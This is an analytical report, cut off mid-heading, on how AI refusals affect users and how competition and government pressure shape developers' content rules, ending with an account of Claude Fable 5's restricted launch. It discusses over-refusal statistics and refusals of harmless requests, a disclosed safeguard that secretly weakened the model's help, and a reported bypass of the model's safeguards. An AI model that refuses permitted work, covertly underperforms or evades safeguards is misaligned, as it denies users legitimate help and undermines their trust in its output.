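Refusals look far more damaging when people vote on individual replies. On Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models side by side and choose the better one. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. It used a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled replies to separate ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, from technical ones, which cite the model's own limits. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons and ordinary answers won 36%, with many of the rest ending in ties. When compared directly with an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal won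 only 4% of the time. Technical refusals won 16% overall, so users seem to mind them less than ethical ones.

A vote can overstate the commercial loss because the voter already has the alternative on the screen. A paying customer has to find another service, perhaps pay for it, and give up a familiar product and its saved history. A vote also concerns one prompt, whereas a customer judges weeks of use. Only 2.7% of the replies were ethical refusals. At that rate, even a 28-point penalty lowers a model's overall share of wins by less than one point. Arena voters may also be unusually likely to test a model's limits, since the site exists for comparing models.

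The votes are more useful for showing which refusals people resent. OpenAI's moderation tool left 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal unflagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of comparisons on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones, rising to about 15% where the tool detected illegal activity. An unflagged prompt isn't necessarily harmless, but the pattern suggests users accept refusals a little more readily when they can see the reason. Even then, they seldom prefer refusals, so fewer refusals of harmless prompts would remove only part of the penalty for refusing.

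*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from the same site, by then called LMArena, to model how refusals affect market shares. It finds that proprietary models give better answers and hold larger shares but refuse more often than open-weight ones, which lets weaker open-weight models compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the proprietary models could gain share and the market could become more concentrated. The paper's market model lets users choose different providers for different prompts. This seems realistic, because a user can keep a strict assistant for most work and take a few requests elsewhere. But the site has no prices or saved history, so its market shares probably exaggerate how easily users move.

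### How much can better wording help?

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a gentler reply reduces annoyance at being refused. The 480 participants imagined having a harmless or malicious reason for a request, then read a prepared reply. For example, they might want classic jokes to compile a light-hearted book, or to rework them to offend people. The reply was a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a suggestion of a safer topic, a partial answer or a full answer. Participants rated each reply on qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and whether they would use the chatbot again.

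Full answers scored best, whatever the imagined motive. Partial answers, which gave general information without usable detail, came next and lowered positive ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did. Explanations and suggestions ranked between partial answers and flat refusals. The nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested rarely gave partial answers to such requests. One likely reason is that reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked partial answers below other ways of refusing.

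Partial answers look like an easy way to keep users, which supports the approach behind OpenAI's safe completions. But the partial answers in the experiment were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing. The participants had no real task to finish, so a vague reply didn't hold them up. A security tester who needs working attack code would notice the gap at once, and might resent it more than an open refusal. Partial answers that state what the model is withholding may be less popular than the ones in this test.

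*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which explaining refusals raised satisfaction only when refusals were rare. Each of 599 participants rated 18 replies to factual questions. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals, with or without a reason. When there were two, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase that could be due to chance. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

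The model in this experiment refused because it could not find enough information or had found conflicting information, not for safety reasons. The questions came from a test of factual accuracy. Pasch's votes suggest that people react worse to ethical refusals, so we can't tell from the experiment how much a safety explanation would help. The result on frequency may still apply to safety refusals, since even a considerate explanation can sound like an excuse by the fourth time. The people most likely to leave over safety refusals are those who encounter them often.

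Some evidence also comes from real conversations. Kireyev found that with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, users were 16.6 points less likely to continue after a short refusal and 9.6 points less likely after a long one, a drop about 40% smaller. Pasch likewise found that longer ethical refusals won more votes. Neither result proves that adding words helps, because a model may write longer refusals when it can offer something useful instead. Together with the partial-answer experiment, they suggest that better replies could remove perhaps half of the annoyance for people who would accept general information, but better wording will do little for people who need exactly what the model withholds.

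### Who would leave, and how many?

Surveys suggest that complaints about refusals are common, but few people choose their main assistant for its permissiveness. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 AI users in late 2025, mostly through technology forums. Of the 170 who described their biggest frustration, 26 (15%) complained about censorship, the second most common complaint after made-up facts. Most of the censorship complaints were about ChatGPT and Claude. But when asked which feature they most wanted, respondents most often named image and video generation, longer memory, better accuracy, and web access with sources.

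Grok was the only assistant in the survey whose users rated content policy as their main reason for choosing it. The 26 Grok users gave content policy an average importance of 3.69 out of 5. This fits xAI's marketing, but such a small sample of technology enthusiasts is weak evidence about the general public.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) gives better figures for market size. Zou surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June 2026 and weighted the results to match the population of users. About 20% had used Grok in the past month, but only 1.8% made it their main assistant. The figures were 34% and 7% for Claude, and 86% and 58% for ChatGPT. Most Grok users therefore rely mainly on another assistant. Some may turn to Grok when their usual assistant refuses, but Zou did not ask about refusals, and people also use Grok because it is built into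 the social network X.

Users can try another assistant without leaving their current one. In Zou's survey, four in five had tried a second assistant, and 43% used different ones for different tasks. Awan and colleagues surveyed technology enthusiasts and found that 82% used at least two. A user who meets a refusal may therefore take that one task elsewhere and keep the subscription. Claude had the highest share of paying users in Zou's survey, at 34%, and handled a third of coding tasks. Its refusals evidently hadn't stopped it from attracting paying customers. However, Zou ran the survey in the month Fable 5 launched, so it may not reflect complaints about that model.

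The demand is stronger where the restricted content is the product. In February 2023, the companion app Replika blocked erotic role-play, which had been a feature for paying subscribers. Many users protested, and the following month its maker, Luka, restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The reversal suggests that Luka saw the anger as a business problem, but the protests don't measure how many people would have cancelled. These users had lost what they were paying for, which is a bigger loss than an occasional refused answer from a general assistant.

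In every age group Zou surveyed, between 28% and 38% of users had used an AI assistant for companionship. Most of them may never want sexual content, so the figure is only an upper limit on that part of the market. Specialised sellers remain much smaller than the large assistants, and we can't tell from Venice's user numbers or the download counts for uncensored models how many people came for permissiveness.

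Probably a few per cent of users care enough about permissiveness to choose their main assistant for it. A larger group, perhaps one in ten or more, occasionally wants something their usual assistant refuses. The first group probably includes many role-play users and some writers, security testers and people who object to restrictions on principle. More accurate classifiers and more helpful partial answers could satisfy much of the occasional demand, but people who want explicit fiction or working attack code will still look elsewhere.

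All of these studies concern people using chatbots, and business customers may behave differently. A company whose automated pipeline stops at every refusal can calculate how much money each one costs. If its software already works with several providers, it can send its requests to another model the same day. There may be few such companies, but losing one could cost a developer more revenue than losing thousands of occasional users.

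## Have mainstream developers loosened their rules because of competition?

If refusals drive some customers away, developers have a commercial reason to refuse less. Since early 2025, OpenAI and Meta have said they want their models to discuss more controversial subjects, and models in general now do so to some extent. But OpenAI and Anthropic have become stricter about biology and hacking. Competition probably contributed to the loosening, but few documents connect a particular change to a rival. Political pressure and new training methods explain some of the same changes at least as well.

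### Do models refuse fewer controversial requests?

The most detailed record, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025), covers the summer of 2025. Every two weeks, Dai and colleagues asked the same models to repeat the same 3,121 Wikipedia articles, on 421 topics such as gun policy and freedom of speech in China, and recorded which ones the models refused. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the articles. GPT-5, released that August, refused 1.2%, which Dai and colleagues take as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that it refuses less.

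The stated reasons for the refusals cast doubt on that. GPT-4.1 cited the article's length in 69.8% of its refusals, and GPT-5 in 5.2%. Excluding those refusals, GPT-4.1 refused about 1.2% of the articles and GPT-5 about 1.1%. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, though. GPT-4.1 called an article on the persecution of the Uyghurs too long to repeat, yet it had repeated longer articles more than 380 times. Other length refusals may have been genuine, since the articles it refused most often were about Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and Wikipedia's articles on such people are very long. GPT-5 was hardly more willing than GPT-4.1 to repeat sensitive material if every length refusal was genuine, but it refused less than a third as often if they were all pretexts.

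GPT-4.1 is also an awkward baseline, because GPT-5's system card lists GPT-4o and o3 as the predecessors of the main GPT-5 models, and the study tested neither. The count also leaves out replies in which a model silently cut or replaced part of the text, a practice that Dai and colleagues describe as increasingly common in newer models like GPT-5. OpenAI trained GPT-5 for safe completions, so some of the old refusals may have become partial answers.

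Refusals on some topics became more common during the study, without any announcement. In late August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's image abroad rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two articles on abortion, after refusing none in that category before. Texas legislators passed a bill that week allowing private lawsuits against people who distribute abortion medication.

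Each topic has only about ten articles, and a model may refuse a text one day and repeat it the next, so jumps like these could be chance. To check, Dai and colleagues resent several abortion articles to GPT-4.1, 100 times each. The model refused one article 75 times, though it had never refused it before, which shows how much a single fortnightly check can miss. They conclude that abortion refusals probably rose, but they can only guess why. Competition is an unlikely reason, since it would have pushed OpenAI to refuse less.

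SpeechMap, a volunteer project started by a pseudonymous developer, uses harder requests. It asks models to write contentious speech, such as satire, criticism of a government or an unpopular moral argument, and scores each model by the share of requests it fully carries out. In April 2025, two months after OpenAI publicly embraced "intellectual freedom", SpeechMap found that OpenAI's models had grown more reluctant on politics over time, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* adds that GPT-4.1 was slightly more willing than the model before it, but less willing than OpenAI's earlier releases. Around the end of 2025, SpeechMap ranked 19 developers by their recent models. xAI came first, Mistral second, Google seventh, OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th.

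In SpeechMap's next ranking, in 2026, Google had climbed to fourth and Anthropic had slipped to 19th. Google's newer models probably answer more of these requests, although a rank also depends on what other developers release. SpeechMap then replaced the AI model that judges the answers with Grok 4.1 Fast, which is made by one of the ranked developers. With the new judge, Google rose to third and Anthropic fell to 20th without any change in their own models, and Claude Haiku 4.5's score dropped from 27.1% to 20.8%. The average across all 269 models barely moved, from 63.8% to 63.6%, so the overall picture is fairly stable, but a difference of a few points between two rankings doesn't show a trend.

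Another repeated test points towards loosening. Big Think interviewed a researcher whose team had asked chatbots for lawful statements that might offend people. Most refused very often. When the team repeated the test a year later, most had become less restrictive, except for Chinese models on subjects sensitive in China. The Future of Free Speech, a research group, warns that some models redirect a request without refusing it. Its partners at Princeton asked for social media posts against a particular view, and some models wrote posts in favour of it 22% of the time. Someone counting only refusals would treat those posts as compliance.

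Models have probably become somewhat more willing to produce lawful but controversial speech. The change is clearest at Google, the evidence for OpenAI is conflicting, and there is little sign of change at Anthropic.

### Refusals to criticise restrictive leaders

Developers compete for users, but their models still refuse some plainly lawful requests. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six developers to write protest flyers and limericks about governments and their leaders. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 14% of requests about five places that tolerate such criticism, including the UK and Taiwan, and 34% of requests about five countries that punish it, including Thailand and Turkey. The figure for China was 45%, according to AEI, a US think tank.

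The researchers sent the requests in English from Australia, so no Thai or Saudi law applied to them. They had switched off the cloud companies' optional filters, so the refusals most likely came from the models' training. American models refused too. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles but declined to write them against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarch. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then criticised leaders of freer countries.

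The Oversight Board tested the models in a single month, so its results can't show whether these refusals are becoming more or less common. Its averages also cover all ten models, including two from DeepSeek. The Board couldn't identify the cause of the refusals. Training data may reflect censored media, safety training may have made models more likely to refuse anything that could put a protester at risk, or developers may have chosen to be careful.

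If developers were competing hard to refuse less, these refusals would be an easy place to start. A flyer about the Saudi crown prince is legal in the countries where American developers have most of their customers, and writing one doesn't give anyone a weapon. Developers may not have noticed the problem, or too few customers may ask for such flyers to make it worth fixing.

### Have they also loosened on dangerous subjects?

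Developers have gone in different directions where the possible harm is serious. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade someone on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Recent GPT and Claude models complied with almost none of these requests, an improvement on earlier versions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of them without a jailbreak, and the paper concludes that Gemini had worsened. All three companies face much the same competitors, so competition alone can't explain why two became stricter and one looser. Competition might still explain Google's direction if Google worried more than the others about seeming restrictive.

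OpenAI and Anthropic are generally blocking more requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Opus 4.7 became much stricter on protein design, and Weidener and colleagues measured a 65% drop in its ability to separate harmless requests from dual-use ones. OpenAI tightened its cybersecurity safeguards with GPT-5.6. Both companies accepted more false positives while rivals were releasing strong models every few months.

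A developer's permissiveness on speech is a poor predictor of its permissiveness on biology. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.20 in reasoning mode have almost the same SpeechMap score, but only Grok reliably refused the plainly harmful protein-design requests.

A model's test score may also change without any decision about policy. In SpeechMap's test, Grok 4.20 carried out 98.2% of requests when it reasoned before answering and 62.6% when it didn't. xAI probably didn't want one model to follow two such different policies. SpeechMap suggests that training a model to reason can shift other behaviour if nobody monitors it, or that xAI tuned the model's willingness to comply in only one mode. OpenAI's forecast of slightly more rule-breaking sexual content from GPT-5.6 is a similar case. Showing that a company loosened its rules deliberately therefore requires evidence of what it wrote and decided,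 as well as its models' scores.

### What changed in OpenAI's written rules

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, was a clear step towards permissiveness. OpenAI said it embraced intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. It intended one section, "Stay in bounds", to cover every reason a model should have for refusing a request. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the new text described refusing to discuss a topic as a form of agenda. OpenAI still expected its models to decline when an answer would facilitate harm, but it no longer accepted controversy as a reason to refuse.

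The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec reorganises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. The harm section still requires models to respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, although putting what people want ahead of harm minimisation sounds like a loosening of the rules.

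Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the previous one and judged them philosophically and practically similar. The absolute prohibitions were unchanged, and the order in which a model obeys OpenAI, developers and users was essentially the same. One rule became weaker, since users can now override a model's duty to control the side effects of its actions, which nobody outside OpenAI could do before. That matters for AI agents that delete files or send emails, but it has little to do with which questions a model will answer.

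Much of the new guidance concerns judgment, with models expected to use past conversations and other context to work out what a person intends. This could mean fewer refusals for a novelist whose earlier chats make the purpose obvious, and more for someone whose earlier questions look suspicious. As Mowshowitz reads it, a model should warn people when it thinks they are making a mistake and then let them make it. This treats users with more respect, but earlier versions didn't usually treat a user's bad decision as grounds for refusal either.

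OpenAI did not cite competition when explaining its 2025 and 2026 changes. It made its main change on controversial subjects in early 2025, justified it by appealing to users' freedom, and mostly kept it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the 2026 revision by saying that more capable models take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

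### Which decisions followed a rival?

The table lists the main decisions for which a company or executive gave a reason or aim. The last column shows how strong the evidence is that competition over permissiveness led to each one.

| Date | Decision | Stated reason or aim | Evidence of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI embraces intellectual freedom in its Model Spec | Fewer arbitrary restrictions on users | Consistent with it |
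| February 2025 | Google co-founder Sergey Brin tells AI staff to stop building "nanny products" | Trust users and win the AI race | Shows it, in one executive's reasoning |
| By April 2025 | Meta tunes its Llama models to answer more contested political questions | Avoid favouring particular views | Consistent with it |
| Late 2025 | xAI changes Grok 4 Fast's instructions after a low SpeechMap score | Reduce refusals | Shows it, at a company that sells permissiveness |
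| October 2025 | OpenAI promises an adult mode for ChatGPT | Let verified adults create erotica | Consistent with it |
| March 2026 | OpenAI puts the adult mode on hold | Work on things that more users want | Went the other way |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 | A request from the US government | Went the other way |

Brin's memo is the best evidence that competition affected how a large developer thinks about refusals. Fortune, citing the New York Times, reports that it went to employees working on Gemini. According to 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’*, Brin wrote that competition had accelerated immensely and that the final race to artificial general intelligence had begun. He then suggested ways for Google to speed up, including a 60-hour working week and simpler technical solutions. In the last point that The Verge Today describes, he complained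 that Google's AI products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" and said that the company had to trust its users. Brin therefore treated excessive filtering as one reason Google could lose the race.

The passages reporters quoted from Brin's memo name no competitor. Fortune (2025) links his renewed efforts to ChatGPT, whose release in 2022 caught Google off guard. But ChatGPT was not an especially permissive product, and SpeechMap found OpenAI's models growing more reluctant on political topics around the time of the memo. If Brin had ChatGPT in mind, he was probably more concerned that filters made Gemini slower and more annoying to use than that OpenAI allowed things Google prohibited. Competition on quality can therefore lead to fewer refusals even when no rival advertises permissiveness.

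Google also had a painful experience with Gemini's image generator. In February 2024 users found that it kept producing inaccurate, non-white images of figures such as popes and medieval Vikings. Fortune (2024) reports that a largely right-wing backlash followed and that investors' selling cut the value of Google's parent company by $90 billion. Although the images weren't refusals, they came from the same kind of heavy-handed correction, and Brin said publicly that Google had messed up. That episode could well have turned an executive against "nanny products" even without a race against OpenAI.

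It is also unclear how much the memo changed. Brin was giving advice, and Google (2026) still describes safety filters outside the model that block or steer harmful output, with stricter protections for users under 18. But Google's models moved in the direction Brin wanted. They rose in SpeechMap's ranking, and Gemini 3 Pro accepted requests for extreme persuasion that GPT and Claude declined. If the memo contributed to both results, some of Google's gain in openness came with a loss of safety that has little to do with trusting ordinary users.

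xAI's response to SpeechMap is a more direct case of competition, though on a small scale. Its Grok 4 Fast models scored about 78%, while xAI's models usually score above 90%. After SpeechMap published the result, someone from xAI asked for a retest. The company had changed the model's system prompt to reduce refusals, and the scores rose to 94.1% with reasoning and 97.9% without it. A public comparison with other developers had led a company to refuse less. However, permissiveness was already part of xAI's image, so a low score threatened something it was selling. OpenAI and Anthropic had much lower rankings and stayed near the bottom.

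The evidence that competition led Meta to loosen its rules is weak. All Global News' *AI Chatbot Controversy Test* reports that Meta tuned its latest Llama models to answer more questions on debated political subjects and to avoid favouring one side. Meta's stated aim was neutrality. Concern about losing users to less restrictive models could also explain the change, but so could concern about politicians accusing the company of bias.

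### The adult mode that OpenAI promised and shelved

OpenAI's adult mode was the largest loosening any leading developer announced, but the company did not carry it out. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would let verified adults create erotica, and the launch was due in the first quarter of 2026. TechSpot presents the plan as a response to what some users wanted and contrasts OpenAI's caution with Grok, which already had a "Spicy" mode. The timing is consistent with competition, since xAI and many companion apps were offering sexual content and some adults were presumably going there for it. But Altman could have seen the same demand in users' complaints without considering competitors.

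OpenAI delayed the launch of its "adult mode" more than once. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode' even further* quotes a company spokesperson saying that OpenAI still wanted to release the mode but wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as intelligence, personality and personalisation. Later in March 2026, OpenAI put the mode on indefinite hold. It again said it was concentrating on other products, the reason it had also given for closing its video app, Sora.

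The OECD's *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, instead attributes OpenAI's decision to employees' and investors' worries about social harm and damage to the company's reputation. Both accounts may be true, since a company with limited staff will drop a controversial feature sooner than an uncontroversial one.

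Competition doesn't always lead developers of general-purpose assistants to loosen their rules. If OpenAI's explanation is right, it may even have helped to end the adult mode. The company chose to focus on making ChatGPT smarter and more personal, which is where it competes with Google and Anthropic for most users. Erotica would have attracted a smaller group and required working age checks. Investors' worries also suggest that competition can discourage explicit content, because a company that sells to schools, employers and governments can lose more from a scandal than it gains from people who want explicit stories.

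### Other reasons to refuse less

Political pressure explains the changes in political speech at least as well as competition does. Dai and colleagues point out that OpenAI announced its commitment to intellectual freedom in February 2025, shortly after the change of administration in Washington. That July, the Trump administration said it would contract only for language models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". In October, OpenAI published research showing that GPT-5 had 30% less political bias than its earlier models. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) notes that critics in both parties had been asking for proof of neutrality, and that companies had little idea how to comply with the July order.

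OpenAI's method for measuring bias also gave it a reason to reduce refusals. According to The Decoder, the company scored replies on five kinds of bias, one of which was refusing a political question without good reason. Under that definition, a model that declines to discuss abortion or immigration counts as biased even if it treats both sides alike. A company that wants to prove its neutrality to the government will then train its models to answer more.

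Political and commercial pressure are hard to separate because the US government is also a customer. A developer that loses a federal contract over a "woke" model loses revenue, possibly to a rival. But the government decides what counts as neutral, and its pressure would exist even if every rival refused just as often. This pressure applies mainly to political opinions, so it can't explain why OpenAI planned to allow erotica or why Anthropic reduced its biology refusals.

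Technical improvements account for some of the rest. GPT-5's training in safe completions would have reduced outright refusals even if OpenAI had kept every rule the same. Anthropic's retrained biology classifier for Fable 5 is another example. In cases like these, competition may affect how much money and effort a company puts into fixing false positives without affecting what it is willing to allow.

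Users' complaints are the hardest explanation to tell apart from competition. A company may respond to complaints because it wants a better product, or because it fears that the people complaining will leave for a rival. Complaints about censorship are common enough for a product team to notice without looking at any rival's figures, so they are a plausible reason for the adult mode and for parts of the 2025 Model Spec.

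The lack of documents naming a rival is only weak evidence against the idea that competition played a role. Companies prefer to explain looser rules in terms of users' freedom, and few would publicly admit that they relaxed a safeguard to keep up with a rival. Brin's memo was internal and became public only because reporters obtained it. Other companies could have similar memos.

The pattern across domains is also inconclusive. Developers loosened their rules most on political speech, where refusing brings complaints and answering rarely does serious harm, and tightened them most on biology and hacking, where one bad answer could be catastrophic. Competition would produce that pattern if it put equal pressure on every rule and developers relaxed only the less important ones. Political pressure would produce it too, because the government that objected to "woke" AI also wanted tighter control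 over the most capable models.

Government control has also directly counteracted competitive pressure. When OpenAI introduced the GPT-5.6 models in mid-2026, it delayed a wider release at the US government's request. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government was concerned about cybersecurity, as it had been when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. OpenAI stressed that its strongest GPT-5.6 model had its most robust safeguards so far. A delay loses a developer more business than a strict filter does, since customers can't buy the product at all, but the government was putting similar pressure on Anthropic, a main rival. A developer has less reason to fear losing customers by being cautious when its rivals face the same restriction.

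## What happened when Anthropic launched a heavily restricted model?

After Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its customers wanted fewer refusals while the US government wanted tighter safeguards. The launch is the best-documented case so far of a heavily restricted model entering a competitive market. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, suspended it three days later because of export controls, and brought it back on 1 July with stricter cybersecurity filters. It loosened the safeguards in August and September, partly because customers had complained. There is little evidence, however, that many people left for a rival because of refusals.

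### A strict model now or a better-calibrated one later

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. In April, Anthropic had released the first model of this class only to selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. To prepare one for general sale, Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards.

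When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifiers sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model. They did the same with offensive cybersecurity work and suspected attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities by distillation. Because Fable 5 had a wide safety margin, they also redirected much ordinary security work.

The change was greatest in biology, where Anthropic's classifiers had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it now blocked more because it had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and because its models could do more real scientific work. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Researchers need that skill to design gene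 therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic knew it was blocking too much. In August, it explained that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and that a broad block let people in other fields use the model in the meantime. It did not mention rivals, but a delay hurts a developer more when its competitors release strong models every few months. Competition may therefore have made Fable 5 stricter at launch, by giving Anthropic a reason to release it before the more precise classifier was ready.

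### Who met the restrictions?

Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, and the company said Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the others. But this overall rate didn't reflect how unevenly the restrictions fell. Outside testers soon found subjects in which Fable 5 was hardly available.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collects testers' results. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that Fable 5 used its fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions, but still ranked first. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the model refused about 35%. Another testing company, Vals AI, reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

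How much the restrictions hurt customers depended heavily on whether they had a fallback. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered blocked requests. Customers who used the model through the API got only a refusal unless they had switched the fallback on. Vals AI scored Fable 5 both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the fallback, it got 93% right and came second. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 56% and came 94th. A developer of science software who had not set up the fallback would have been better off with any of dozens of weaker models.

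Vals AI's overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by one percentage point on the tasks it completed itself, and the safeguards widened the gap to two points when the diverted tasks were included. General users could reasonably regard the restrictions as a minor nuisance, but biologists who paid for Fable 5 mostly got Opus 4.8.

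### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic responded fastest to a complaint about a much smaller restriction. It had disclosed in its 319-page system card that Fable 5 would, without telling users, give deliberately weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large language models. In the passage, which the developer Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic listed possible methods, including changing the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

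Anthropic was worried about accelerating other developers whose models might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards, according to the passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. It already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the safeguard served its commercial interests as well as its stated concern about safety. This made the safeguard easy to distrust.

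*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that criticism spread within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" made it more plausible that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

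Secretly weakening answers was worse for customers than openly refusing would have been. After a refusal, a customer can rephrase the request or try another model, but a customer who doesn't know an answer was weakened may rely on it. Because users couldn't tell which answers Anthropic had weakened, even those whose work was unaffected had a reason to trust the model less.

By the next day Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers to respond to new threats, and that it was working to reduce them quickly. Any increase might partly have reflected errors becoming easier to notice. The hidden safeguard could also misjudge a harmless request, but the user would have seen a poor answer and probably blamed the model.

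Within about a day, public anger forced Anthropic to disclose what it was doing, but the company kept the restriction. Its revised system card describes a safeguard that sends these requests to an Opus model, as the other classifiers do.

### The government wanted more blocking

On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

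Anthropic classed the bypass as minor, partly because weaker models could do the same tasks. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

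The added false positives were damaging because they affected coding, one of the model's main selling points. Customers had been complaining about overblocking since launch, and Anthropic had promised to reduce it. But the export controls had stopped all sales of the model for nearly three weeks, so the government's demands outweighed customers' complaints. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on future releases, so government pressure probably continued after July.

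Harvey (2026) reports in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* that developers reacted to the returned model in different ways. Some became convinced that Anthropic had made it less intelligent. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that an outside benchmarking company found within a day that the model was the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it notifies users of a fallback, but its coding tool showed the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. A customer who missed that entry would have thought that Fable 5 itself had got worse.

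### What Anthropic loosened

The table classifies Anthropic's main changes by the three ways to refuse less: permitting more, recognising harmless requests more accurately, and tolerating more misses.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Anthropic promises to make the AI-development safeguard visible | None of the three, since the restriction stays |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a classifier that blocks more harmless coding requests | A tightening |
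| 7 August | Biology fallbacks drop by about 85% | Mostly better recognition, with a narrower safety margin |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 has about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session | A new permission and better recognition |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 costs less, and Anthropic has expanded vetted access | Neither changes what general users may ask |

By August, Fable 5's refusals of harmless biology questions had become a running joke. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes an observer saying the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Some users also reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

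The August update left Anthropic's policy on dangerous biology largely unchanged. The company had considered most of the newly allowed questions false positives from the start, and it unblocked them once its classifier could recognise them. The update also narrowed the safety margin, which may have let a few more dangerous questions through.

In August, Anthropic said that total biology-related fallbacks had dropped by 85%. In September, it applied the same figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Dual-use requests were still falling back, so an 85% drop in harmless elementary fallbacks alone would have reduced the total by less. Both descriptions can be right only if harmless elementary requests made up nearly all the fallbacks at launch. That is plausible for a classifier that blocked almost everything, and it would mean that the launch safeguards mostly inconvenienced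 people who posed no risk.

Anthropic also improved the answers people got when the classifier blocked their requests. In August it was sending blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, the previous fallback. A better fallback makes a strict threshold less annoying without allowing anything new on the stronger model. But it also gives malicious users more help, so this option has a limit too.

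### A new line for software vulnerabilities

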